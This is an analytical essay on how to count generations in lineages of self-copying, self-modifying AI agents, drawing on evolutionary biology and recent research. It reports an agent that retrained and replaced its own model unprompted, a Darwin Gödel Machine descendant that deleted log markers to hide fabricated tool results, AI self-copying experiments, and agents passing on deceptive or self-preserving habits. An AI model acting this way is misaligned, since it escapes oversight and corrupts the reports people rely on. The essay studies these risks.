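A useful language model contains far more information than its genome could hold. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, has 600 million weights and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. It does not store that text word for word and could not write it out. Hintze therefore tested whether such a model could train its child on samples of its own output.

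The genome for this experiment produced two programs. The first collected text that the parent wrote without any prompt. The second built a child network with the same design but random weights, and trained it to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token in that text. The child also trained on the genome at regular intervals. Qwen was too small to devise such a genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to write one that Claude had supplied.

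Seven standard tests measured how much ability reached the child. For each test:

recovery = (child's score − chance) ÷ (parent's score − chance)

If guessing scores 25%, the parent 55% and the child 35%, recovery is 10 ÷ 30, or a third. After training on 2 billion tokens, the child's average recovery was also about a third. The child was much better at copying the genome than at recovering the parent's abilities. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the child's genomes worked, and many were exact copies. One genome from a child trained on 800 million tokens even trained a grandchild, although the study measured abilities only in the first generation.

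More training might close some of the gap. One fitted curve levels off at a recovery of about 0.41, but a straight line fits equally well. Training the 2-billion-token child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, and training 100 children on five times as much text each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

The losses followed a pattern. The child kept more of the facts that its parent was surest of, and agreed with its parent less on kinds of text that the parent seldom wrote unprompted. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares retraining on one parent's output to asexual reproduction in a small population, where rare variants disappear by chance. Biologists call this genetic drift. If a fact appears in a share p of the parent's samples, the chance that it is missing from all n of them is:

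(1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 samples, a fact that appears once in 100 samples is almost certain to reach the child, but one that appears once in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being missing. A lineage that learns only from its own output can't easily recover a missing fact. This calculation is too simple for Qwen's child, which also learned from probabilities for words that its parent didn't write, but it shows why rare knowledge is the most likely to be lost.

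Real data from outside can slow the loss of diversity, as immigrants do in a small population. In Gilestro's model, if each generation adds m real examples to a much larger inherited set, the lineage keeps about 2m ÷ (2m + 1) of the original diversity. Adding one example per generation keeps about two-thirds, and adding ten keeps about 95%, however large the inherited set is. Protecting a particular rare fact takes many more examples. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 real examples, adding 10,000 in a given generation gives only a 63% chance of including it.

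A single copying event can thus transmit one part of a parent almost perfectly and another badly. If every generation recovered a third of its parent's margin over chance, a great-grandchild would have about 4% of the founder's margin but could still carry the founder's exact genome. Selection could keep building on a genetic difference, while an advantage in knowledge would mostly vanish before it could spread. We therefore have to check separately whether descendants inherit each part. Even two measures of one trait can diverge. In the owl lineages of Vo and colleagues, mentions of owls kept falling after the first generation, while the internal trace of the preference levelled off.

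### What the environment supplied

All of these systems need outside help to reproduce, but some need more than others. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) describes a network that learns to output its own weights. When the network also had to classify images, training improved its classification but made its copying worse. Schmidgall objects in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) that such a network relies on outside machinery to train it and to turn its output into another network.

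Schmidgall's own system is a close forerunner of the retrained models. A program trains a network to write out the program's code, saves the network's output as a new file and runs it. In an evolving version, each program made two offspring with random changes to the learning rate and the size of the network. At most 16 programs could run at once, and monitoring software shut down the oldest when a new one exceeded that limit. Programs that trained quickly were more likely to reproduce before being shut down, and the average training time fell from 175 to 41 seconds over the course of 500 programs.

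The network's role in this is unclear because the program keeps its own code in memory and checks the network's output against it, so it could have written the same file without the network. Under Doubrovinski's definition, a machine is a self-reproducer only if removing it stops the copying of its code. The retrained models come closer to meeting this requirement because the box gets the next genome only from the trained model, so deleting that model before it wrote anything would prevent any offspring.

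At the other extreme, an environment may supply no copying procedure. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world filled with about 524,000 random programs, each 32 bytes long. The software repeatedly joined two programs, ran the combined code and split the result in half. Some programs happened to copy themselves over their partners, and these spread. The early copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, but later ones needed only a few, which left room for code that solved mathematical tasks. These compact copiers relied on a block-copy instruction built into the simulated processor. When the researchers removed it, another way of copying evolved, but much more slowly.

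| System | What the parent supplies | What the environment supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's machine | Constructor, copier and description | A grid of cells and the rules by which they change |
| Network that outputs its weights | Predictions of its own weights | Training, and the means to turn the output into another network |
| Programs that train networks to write their code | Code, training procedure and random changes | A computer, and software that shuts down the oldest program |
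| Random 32-byte programs | Any copying code that arises | A simulated processor, pairing, mutations and tests |
| Retrained models | A genome that specifies the network and its training | Python and its libraries, computing power, the prompt, random sampling, and limits on reproduction |
| Qwen and its child | A genome, sample text and token probabilities | Software and computing power, plus a founder that people had already trained |

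The retrained models rely heavily on the box but, like the public OpenClaw code, it is the same for all of them. The differences their descendants inherit therefore come from the genomes.

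## Changing itself without making a copy

An agent can also change while its lineage stays the same size. If BobClaw rewrites its persona file, fixes a bug in its scaffold or fine-tunes its weights, and saves the result over the old version, there is still one BobClaw. A model might even edit its weights directly, without a training run. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) tests this partly by having a model repair a damaged copy of itself, although repairing a copy is not an in-place change.

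The answer to question 1 is no. However large the change, it produces no new agent, so no generation has passed. A caterpillar changes more in becoming a butterfly than most offspring differ from their parents, but it is still the same insect. The answer to question 2 is also no, because no descendants share the difference unless the agent copies itself later. On question 3, the edit can affect only how long this one agent lasts.

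Changing in place is also risky because the agent has only one version of itself. If each edit has a 1% chance of breaking it beyond repair, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 edits. If a parent makes these edits only in its copies, about one copy in a hundred is lost and the parent keeps running.

### An agent that replaced its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the security lab Irregular published in September 2026, describes an agent that changed its own model without being told to. In the test environment, the same open-weight model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into a fictional query language called kelp, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

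The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could deploy a new model. It traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version. This changed both the application and all future instances of the coding agent.

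Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The changes could also go beyond the repair. Irregular showed that an updated model could repeat sensitive information without access to the original source, and that this kind of training could remove a learned refusal.

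Whether the same agent remains depends on how we define an agent. If an agent is its weights, then one agent ended and another replaced it. That view has some appeal if the new version does things the old one refused to do. But the system still has one coding agent, with the same job and scaffold, so for counting descent it is simpler to say that one agent changed. Neither description adds a generation, because the number of agents did not increase. The exception would be if a session kept running on the old weights after a session on the new weights had started. There would then be two agents for a while, and the older one could still copy itself.

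If ten coding agents loaded the same weight file, one agent's update to that file would change all ten. For the other nine, this would be a change in their surroundings, as when a company replaces the model behind its paid API. The update would create no difference among the ten for selection to act on.

### Selection by survival alone

Some philosophers and biologists think selection can act on things that never reproduce. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, quotes an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay while the quartz grains survive and collect on beaches. No grain has offspring, but the average resistance to weathering of the remaining grains rises.

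The same can happen to agents. Suppose that none of 100 agents ever copies itself. Fifty have a trait that gives them a 90% chance of surviving each month, and the other 50 have a 60% chance. The expected numbers are:

| Month | With the trait | Without it | Total | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 75 | 60% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 18 | 58.5 | 69% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 10.8 | 47.3 | 77% |

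Selection has raised the trait's share from 50% to 77%. If we count each survivor as its own descendant, the Price equation attributes the whole change to selection. The shares match those in the earlier population of exact copiers, where agents with the rent line left three copies and the others left two, because 90 to 60 is the same ratio as 3 to 2.

A hundred of those copiers, however, would have become 1,750 after three rounds, 1,350 of them with the trait, whereas here the number with the trait has fallen from 50 to about 36. Selection has removed agents that lacked the trait but has not added any agents with it. After five years, there is about a 9% chance that any of the 100 is still running.

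The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this weak selection and considers it uninteresting because it can't produce adaptations. Complex adaptations, such as the eye, build up through many small improvements. In Godfrey-Smith's account of selection, multiplication helps because as a useful trait spreads, the next improvement becomes more likely to arise in an individual that already has that trait.

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of a random edit that helps it. The 100 agents will run for about 625 months combined before they all fail, so they will get 0.6 helpful edits on average. If one agent gets a helpful edit, a second must occur in the same agent to build on it. An agent with a 90% monthly survival rate lasts about ten months on average, so it has roughly a 1% chance of getting the second edit. By contrast, a founder with the rent line had 243 descendants after five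 rounds of exact copying, and the second edit could occur in any of them.

Bourrat replies that individuals that only survive could also develop complex adaptations, given enough luck or an enormous population, so the difference is one of probability rather than principle. To find out what such populations lack, Bourrat simulated 5,000 individuals, each with a randomly chosen survival rate of up to 99% per step, and gave one of them the ability to reproduce in various ways.

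| Change to the simulation | Result in a typical run |
|---|---|
| None: individuals only survive or die | The population dies out |
| One individual can produce others, but they can't reproduce | The population dies out after about 700 steps |
| Up to a fifth of its offspring can also reproduce | The population returns to full size, but the best survivors stay at about 5% of it |
| Offspring also inherit their parent's survival rate | The best survivors take over |

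Reproduction therefore kept the population going, but selection could build on past successes only when offspring also inherited what had made their parents successful. In another simulation, mutations could change how reliably parents passed on the ability to reproduce. After about 100,000 steps, more than 99.5% of individuals could reproduce. Bourrat concludes that reproduction can itself be a product of selection, and that weak selection is not fundamentally different from the usual kind.

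That may be right, but it doesn't make an agent's changes to itself count as generations. Applied to agents, the simulations suggest that if one member of a population that survives without reproducing became able to copy itself faithfully, its descendants would probably take over.

### Survivors that keep changing

Unlike a quartz grain, which can't make itself tougher, an agent can edit itself. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued that the longer a changing system has lasted, the more features it is likely to have gained that help it last. He was defending the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings on Earth form a system that tends to keep conditions suitable for life. There is only one such system, so it can't have evolved by competing with others and reproducing, and Doolittle's argument offers another way it could have gained such features.

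In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) think that selection by survival, in its simplest form, is close to a tautology because it says that survivors have properties that let them survive. They agree with Doolittle that selection by survival can explain more if the survivors also change. They also discuss sequential selection, which concerns the successive states of a single system. For example, suppose an agent picks one of two settings at random whenever it crashes and restarts. It runs for an average of one day with the first setting and nine days with the second. It will spend about 90% of its running time on the second setting, although it has no rivals and no offspring.

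Doolittle's argument weakens the claim that improvements can't accumulate without multiplication. The calculation above assumed rare, random edits, but an agent might notice that it nearly ran out of rent money, correct the cause, and fix a different problem the following week. Wen (2026) surveys self-improving systems in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concludes that they can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones. Wen does not find that they reliably improve at an accelerating rate.

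One agent can therefore accumulate improvements that would otherwise take a large population, but selection among agents doesn't explain them. If an agent raises its own monthly chance of survival from 60% to 90%, that change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. Only that agent carries the improvement, so a single server failure can destroy it. If other agents copied the edit into their own files, it could spread without any agent reproducing. The edit itself would then be multiplying, and we could trace its generations separately from the agents'.

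Arthur and Wilkinson argue that explaining something by its persistence is equally valuable whether or not biologists call the process Darwinian. Sequential selection may well explain why an agent has settled on a particular setting, but it doesn't give the agent any descendants to count.

### New agents without parents

Another argument is that evolution requires new individuals but does not require them to have parents. In *Populations without Reproduction*, Charbonneau (2014) divides reproduction into multiplication, which produces new individuals, and inheritance, which makes them resemble particular earlier ones. Charbonneau argues that evolution needs only the effects of these processes on the whole population. Multiplication replaces lost members, and inheritance preserves changes in the mix of types, an effect Charbonneau calls memory, but other processes could do both.

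In Charbonneau's thought experiment, a researcher makes bacteria that can't reproduce, exposes them to a poison and counts the survivors of each type. The researcher then makes a new population with the types in the same proportions as among the survivors, and repeats the procedure. Eventually the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium has had offspring.

A company could do this with the 100 agents from our example. After the first month, 45 agents with the trait and 30 without it have survived. The company shuts them all down and uses its own master files to start 100 new agents in the same proportion, 60 with the trait and 40 without it. A month later, 54 with the trait and 24 without it have survived, so the company replaces them with 69 and 31. The shares change as they did before, but the population returns to 100 each month, and no agent is the parent of any other.

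In *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, Papale (2020) uses this idea to revise Lewontin's conditions. For minimal selection, a population needs variation that affects fitness, and memory. For selection that can produce adaptations, it also needs regeneration, meaning that some process of multiplication maintains or increases the population's size. The agents that only survive meet the first two conditions, and the company's agents meet all three.

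Papale gives the example of units made up of an animal and the microbes living in it. In a model by Joan Roughgarden, each new unit consists of a host and microbes drawn at random from two pools. Units with more helpful microbes contribute more to the pools, and such units become more common. Each unit may have so many contributors that none stands out as its parent.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, accept that weak selection can act through survival alone, but deny that these examples show the kind of selection that produces complex adaptations. They argue that a mutation that kills the host needn't kill its microbes, which can live elsewhere, so host and microbes don't share a fate closely enough to count as one unit of selection. They compare the bacteria to a swimmer whose every movement someone else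 controls from underwater, because the researcher's actions make the bacteria evolve.

The comparison shows that the bacteria can't evolve without help, but selection can still take place. In the company's case, the trait spreads because agents with it survive better. The company could supply new variation by adding altered master files, so the ability to evolve belongs to the company and its agents together.

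Zhang and Li also object to Papale's definition of memory, under which memory is stronger the more closely a population's successive states resemble each other. Their counterexample has the same numbers as the earlier one with four agents and exact copies, so the more fertile half's share rises from 50% to 75%. This is a standard case of natural selection, but memory is weak under Papale's definition because the population's mix changes so much. Papale could avoid the problem by requiring the population to retain the change that selection produced, rather than its previous mix.

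Even if Charbonneau and Papale are right, their arguments don't make an in-place change a generation. The company starts 100 new agents every month, so we can count each month's agents as a generation even though we can't trace descent from one agent to another. An agent that only edits itself adds no new individuals. It can take part in Papale's minimal selection as one of many different agents, but not if it is the only agent, because then there is no variation.

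### Testing a changed version before keeping it

Some changes that look like in-place changes involve a temporary copy. Suppose BobClaw alters a copy of its files, starts a second agent from that copy, gives both agents the same tests and deletes the one that scores worse. Afterward there is one agent, just as if BobClaw had edited itself, but during the tests there were two, and either could have continued.

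This meets all three conditions. A new agent ran, it had a difference that its descendants would inherit, and that difference affected which agent survived to have descendants. If the new version survived, it is one generation below the old one. If the old version survived, it had one child that left no descendants.

Computer scientists use the same procedure in the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one offspring. The program might start with a row of 20 switches, copy it, flip each switch in the copy with a 1 in 20 chance, and replace the original with the copy if the copy performs at least as well. Programmers usually count every round as a generation. If we count by descent instead, and the offspring replaced its parent in 12 of 100 rounds, the survivor is in generation 12.

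The second version makes selection possible. Suppose half of an agent's edits raise its test score by 4 points and the other half lower it by 10. An agent that applies every edit loses an average of 3 points each time. An agent that compares the two versions and keeps the better one gains an average of 2 points, because it rejects the harmful edits.

This selection is limited because the population returns to one agent after every test. A good edit can't spread to many agents. The procedure also discards any version that scores worse, even if it might have led to something better later, as two weaker children did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

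Repeated edits can still produce large gains. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that an agent with basic coding tools raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of software tasks by editing itself. But the surviving edits are selected for helping on the chosen tests, and they may not help elsewhere. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) describes a way to reduce this problem in systems that repeatedly edit a scaffold around a fixed model. The method limits how many edits a candidate can combine, screens out edits that suit only one benchmark, and removes those that are too small, too expensive or no longer useful. The resulting scaffolds gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks used to select them and up to 4.7 points on five other benchmarks.

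An agent could also run the comparison without a second agent. It could save a backup, edit itself, take the tests and restore the backup if its score fell. Only one version would run at any time, so this would be an in-place change, sometimes followed by a reversal. If the edits and scores were the same, the agent would end up with the same files as in the two-agent procedure, but no generations would have passed.

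The count depends on how the agent arranges its test because the two procedures can leave different results if something interrupts them. If the testing program crashes before it deletes the loser, the first procedure leaves two working BobClaws, each of which can copy itself, while the second leaves one BobClaw and a backup that nobody has started.

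## Learning during an agent's life

Agents also change through experience. Suppose BobClaw learns that one hosting company charges half as much as another and writes this in its notes. If BobClaw then copies itself and sends the notes, its copy starts with knowledge that BobClaw had to acquire. Few animals can pass on what they have learned to their offspring in this way, and the standard theory of evolution mostly assumes that parents don't.

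### Why most animals keep learning and inheritance apart

In the 1880s, the German biologist August Weismann divided an animal's cells into two groups. Germ cells produce eggs and sperm, and the rest form the body. He argued that germ cells give rise to both the body and the germ cells of the next animal, and that nothing that happens to the body changes what the germ cells carry. He cut the tails off mice for five generations, and none of their 901 offspring had a shorter tail.

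Losing a tail is an injury rather than a skill, so the experiment is weak evidence about learning. A better reason to agree with Weismann that learned traits aren't inherited is the lack of a mechanism. A mouse that learns its way through a maze changes the connections between its brain cells, but its body has no known way to write those changes into the DNA of its eggs or sperm. The separation between body and germ cells is weaker in plants. They form germ cells late, from shoots that may have grown for years, so a mutation in one branch can end up in its seeds. People can pass on what they learn without changing their DNA, by teaching their children.

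BobClaw has no such barrier, because the files that guide its behaviour are also the files it sends to its copies. A developer could add one, as in Hintze's retrained models, where training changes the weights but only the genome reaches the offspring. An operator could get a similar result by starting every copy from one master file. The copies would then miss both useful and harmful lessons. Without a barrier, if someone tricks BobClaw into noting down the wrong bank account for rent payments, every copy that receives the notes may pay a stranger.

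### What reaches the copies

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that an agent makes during a task from changes it makes between tasks. For example, an agent changes during a task when it reads an error message and avoids the same mistake for the rest of the conversation, and between tasks when it fine-tunes itself overnight on records of the day's work. The survey counts an agent as self-evolving only if its changes last and affect its later behavior, so following a one-off instruction isn't enough.

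The survey formally defines a rule that takes the agent, the record of its latest task and the feedback on that task, and returns a changed agent for the next task. "Evolving" therefore describes one agent passing through a series of versions. If each version replaces the one before, the agent can go through many versions without producing a new generation.

Whether offspring inherit a change depends on where the agent stored it and what the agent sends when it copies itself, not on when the change happened. A note that BobClaw saves halfway through a task can reach a copy, but an overnight change to an agent's weights won't if the copy downloads the public weights instead. The table compares three ways of copying. The last uses a snapshot, which saves everything on a running machine, including its working memory, so that another machine can resume from the same point.

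| What the agent acquired | It sends its identity files and memory | It sends all its files, including scaffold and weights | It sends a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| Edited code | Lost | Inherited | Inherited |
| Updated weights | Lost | Inherited | Inherited |
| Current conversation | Lost unless saved | Lost unless saved | Inherited |

An agent's learning is most likely to reach its offspring through saved memory, because this is short text that any agent can send. Edited code is the next most likely route. Updated weights rank below code because they are far larger, and an agent that rents its model has no weights of its own. The current conversation is the least likely route.

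A copy that starts from a snapshot has all of its parent's experience up to that moment. After that, the two learn separately. The copying event still marks a new generation, but the number of generations is no longer a good measure of how much a lineage has changed. If a founder learns for a year and then copies itself once, the child may be quite unlike the founder at the start of that year. A lineage that makes an exact copy every day can reach generation 300 without changing.

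### Learning that steers selection without being inherited

What an animal learns can affect evolution even if its offspring inherit none of it. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, explains that a learned behaviour can raise fitness, and that selection then favours genes that make the behaviour faster or more reliable to learn. Over many generations, the behaviour can become an instinct.

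Hinton and Nowlan (1987) built the best-known model of this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each simulated animal had 20 switches in its brain, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations of settings was useful. For each switch, a gene either fixed the right setting, fixed the wrong one, or left the switch open for the animal to set itself. In the first population of 1,000 animals, about half the genes left their switch open, a quarter fixed the right setting, and a quarter fixed the wrong one.

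Each animal had 1,000 attempts to find the useful combination, and set its open switches at random each time. If it succeeded with n attempts to spare, its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to:

1 + 19n/1000

An animal born with every switch right scored about 20, and one that never found the combination scored 1. Offspring inherited a mixture of their two parents' genes, but not the settings either parent had discovered.

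Without learning, an animal with 19 of its 20 genes correct does no better than an animal with none correct, so selection can't favour partial progress. With learning, an animal with ten correct genes and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to try, and its average score is 7.9. One more correct gene cuts the combinations to 512 and raises the average score to 11.6, so each correct gene helps long before the set is complete.

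In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, wrong genes almost disappeared within 50 generations, but many switches stayed open. An animal with five open switches usually needs only about 32 attempts and scores 19.4 on average, so fixing those switches genetically brings little benefit. Without learning, the search never found the combination. Hinton and Nowlan had chosen a problem that was nearly impossible for ordinary selection, so the result shows that learning can help, but not that it usually helps this much.

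An agent whose copies receive only its original files could show the same effect. If those files happen to name a few cheap hosting companies, the agent finds an affordable server sooner and may leave more copies. The names then spread with the files, while the agent's notes from its search stay on its own machine.

In Lamarckian inheritance, the copies would also receive the notes. For neural networks, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* treats inheritance as Lamarckian only if selection acts on the weights a network has after its lifetime of training, rather than on those it has before.

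*Instrumental succession* applies both ideas to the training of language models on human text. The comparison with Lamarck is reasonable, since frequently used phrases become part of the model. The comparison with Baldwin, which the paper calls loose, is weaker because training on text doesn't involve a population of models in which the quicker learners leave more offspring.

### When inheriting the lesson helps

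Inheriting what a parent learned saves time. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* tested this with robots whose bodies also evolve. A newborn robot's body differs from both parents', so it has to learn to move, which takes about 100 trials. Robots that started with their parents' learned controllers learned faster.

But passing on every improvement can also trap a population. *Lamarckian Evolution, the Baldwin Effect and Function Optimization* (Whitley, Gordon and Mathias, 1994) compared the two kinds of learning. Each candidate solution was a string of bits, and "learning" meant searching nearby strings for a better one. In the Lamarckian version, the improved string replaced the original. In the Baldwinian version, the original stayed unchanged but received the improved string's score.

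The Lamarckian search was generally very fast, but on some problems it settled on a solution that was only better than similar ones, while the Baldwinian search found the best overall. This is probably because replacing each string with the nearest good one removes variety that could have produced a better combination. Similarly, if every agent passes on the first workable method it finds for paying rent, the lineage may lose half-formed alternatives that would have led to something better.

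### Three mechanisms compared

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much inherited learning speeds up adaptation. In their model, everyone in a population chooses between two actions, a and b. The environment then favours a with probability p, and b otherwise. Those who chose the favoured action leave m offspring each, and the others leave none. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses a, its long-run growth rate is:

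log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose a would do very well whenever the environment favoured a, but would die out the first time the environment favoured b. Lo and Zhao measure how poorly a population is adapted by how far its growth rate falls below the maximum.

In the main example, p suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has f = 0.6, and everyone else has f = 0.4. The three mechanisms differ in what can happen to this unsuited majority.

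| Mechanism | What happens to the unsuited lineage | Generations until 99% of the shortfall is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It never changes, so the suited lineage has to outgrow it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the gap each generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | A trial change closes up to half of the gap, then learning closes 10% of the rest | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, using the best of ten trial changes | 3.9 |

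Lo and Zhao prove that the order is the same for any sufficiently strict target if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the suited lineage's initial advantage in growth rate. Here Δ is about 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%. Learning here closes 10%, which is enough.

Learning that is too slow can be worse than no learning. If it closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one. Slow learning makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection before the suited lineage can spread.

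Some of the advantage of learning comes from the model's assumptions. Every lesson and every trial change moves the agent in the right direction, and an outside evaluator always picks the best variant. The Darwinian population has no mutations, so it can adapt only through the few individuals that were already suited. Making them ten times rarer delays adaptation by about 28 generations.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents approach that target just as quickly, and generating more variants only gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving while their true growth rate stays below the maximum. Selection can still correct the population, because the suited lineage keeps growing faster, but this may take a very long time. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the agents get close to 0.55 within about ten generations, but their remaining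 disadvantage against the suited lineage is only about half a percent per generation. By the model's formula, the suited lineage would then need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

They cite a real example of a flawed evaluator from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its researchers used markers in the logs to detect when an agent made up tool results, and one descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers.

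The figures of 145, 22 and 6.2 count generations as Lo and Zhao define them, equating a reproductive cycle in biology with a "model or agent improvement cycle" in AI. Every round of their model includes both learning and reproduction, so the number of improvement cycles equals the number of reproductive cycles. A real agent might go through five improvement cycles between copying events. If we counted generations by copying events, learning at 10% per cycle would close 41% of the gap per generation, and the 22 cycles would fit into five generations. An agent that never copied itself could improve just as much over the same 22 cycles without producing a new generation. The model is therefore a good guide to how learning speeds up adaptation, but we can't use it to decide whether an improvement cycle is a generation.

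### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. They expect such systems to evolve faster than organisms. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, one reason is that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds that AI systems could borrow code from unrelated systems, as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from each other.

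The paper separates a breeder scenario, where people choose which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, where reproduction depends on success in an open environment. Its proposed safeguards include controlling replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. If acquired traits are heritable, the second safeguard would need to cover more than models. BobClaw, for example, can pass on everything it has learned in a few pages of notes without changing its model.

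In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that both scenarios meet Lewontin's conditions and that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but he disputes how close such evolution is. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people set the benchmarks that largely determine which of its agents have offspring. He compares the many users who copy and modify open models to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred animals without any central plan. The breeders' aims differed, and some may have been bad, but people still chose which animals bred.

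Müller and colleagues had objected that this comparison is too comforting, because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, unlike the traits farmers bred animals for, such as milk or fur. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is a fair reply to the idea that ability alone creates a drive to escape, but a chess program can't rent a server, so it is weak evidence about agents that already have the means to copy themselves.

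Boudry condensed his argument into a letter to *PNAS*, and the three researchers answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite work by Pan's and Air's teams as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

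The evidence on copying is good, but calling Air's experiment "unauthorized self-copying" is misleading because the researchers had told the agents to do it. The evidence also covers only part of what evolution needs, because the copies in the chain from Canada to India were exact, leaving no differences for selection to act on.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, since its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is persuasive for a model that a company serves to millions of users, but less so for the agents built on that model. If one agent's notes describe a way to trick users into paying for more servers, and its copies receive those notes, deception affects how many descendants the agent leaves, even though the company's model never changes.

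Much of the disagreement about timing depends on how many generations dangerous traits would need. Boudry writes that a desire for self-preservation would have to come from direct programming or "thousands of generations of blind selection". That figure seems to be based on organisms, which mutate randomly and can't inherit what their parents learned. An agent that notices it nearly lost its server and writes down how to avoid this could pass on a self-preserving habit in one generation. But inherited learning doesn't particularly favour such habits. Lo and Zhao's agents move towards whatever their evaluator rewards, so if it rewards obedience, faster learning brings more obedient agents sooner. How soon dangerous traits would appear depends on what the agents are learning to do and on who or what judges the results, so neither side's biological examples settle the question.

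### Whether design replaces selection

If agents can improve their offspring by design, selection might seem to have nothing left to do. Take the earlier agent whose edits each raised its test score by 4 points or lowered it by 10, and let h be the share of edits that help. If the agent keeps every edit, its average gain is:

4h − 10(1 − h)

If the designer tests each altered copy against the original and keeps the better one, the average gain is 4h points. Selection therefore adds 10(1 − h) points per edit, so it matters less as the designs get better. It adds 5 points at h = 0.5, 1 point at h = 0.9, and nothing if the designer never makes a mistake. Design supplies the variation in each case.

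Learning can also weaken selection by making agents more alike. The four agents that save 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 of their income leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 copies, or five copies per unit of saving. Suppose their copies follow the same rule. In one version, all copies are exact. In the other, each agent learns during its life and passes on a saving rate halfway between its own and 0.6.

| | Average after round 1 | Selection term in round 2 | Transmission term in round 2 | Average after round 2 |
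|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.50 | +0.060 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Inherited learning | 0.55 | +0.014 | +0.018 | 0.58 |

The learners end up saving more, but selection contributes less than a quarter as much in the second round, because the low savers have already caught up halfway. Their learning appears in the transmission term instead. If this continued, all the agents would soon save 0.6, and selection on saving would stop.

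This happens only because all the agents are learning the same thing. If half of them learned to save and the other half learned to spend everything on advertising, design would make the two groups differ more, and selection would have more variation to act on than before. Selection would also return if 0.6 were the wrong target and even a few agents inherited a better one, like the suited lineage in Lo and Zhao's model.

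A designed change also doesn't have to be selected by a person. A farmer who saves seed from the best plants selects among variants that nobody designed. BobClaw might do the opposite by designing a copy that keeps three months' rent in reserve, then leaving it to survive on its own. The copy's traits would be designed, but whether it had any descendants would depend on the price of servers.

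## Counting generations when several kinds of event are mixed

A real lineage would probably mix several of these events. Suppose we have a complete record of one line of descent, from a founder to an agent that is running today. It contains 20 copying events: 13 made exact copies, 5 made copies with edited identity files, and 2 made copies with fine-tuned weights. The agents also edited their own memories a total of 40 times, but never passed those memories to their copies.

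There are at least four ways to count what happened.

| What we count | Total | What the total tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Copying events | 20 | How many times the line has reproduced |
| Copies with a new heritable difference | 7 | How many times the inherited material has changed |
| Copies with new weights | 2 | How many times the model has changed |
| Changes of any kind | 47 | How much the agents changed, whether or not their copies inherited it |

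The number of generations is 20, because only the copying events added agents. The other totals are useful, but treating them as generation counts leads to mistakes.

The error is largest for population growth. If every agent leaves two copies and then shuts down, the founder has 1,048,576 descendants after 20 generations. Someone who counted seven generations would expect 128, and someone who counted 47 would expect about 140 trillion.

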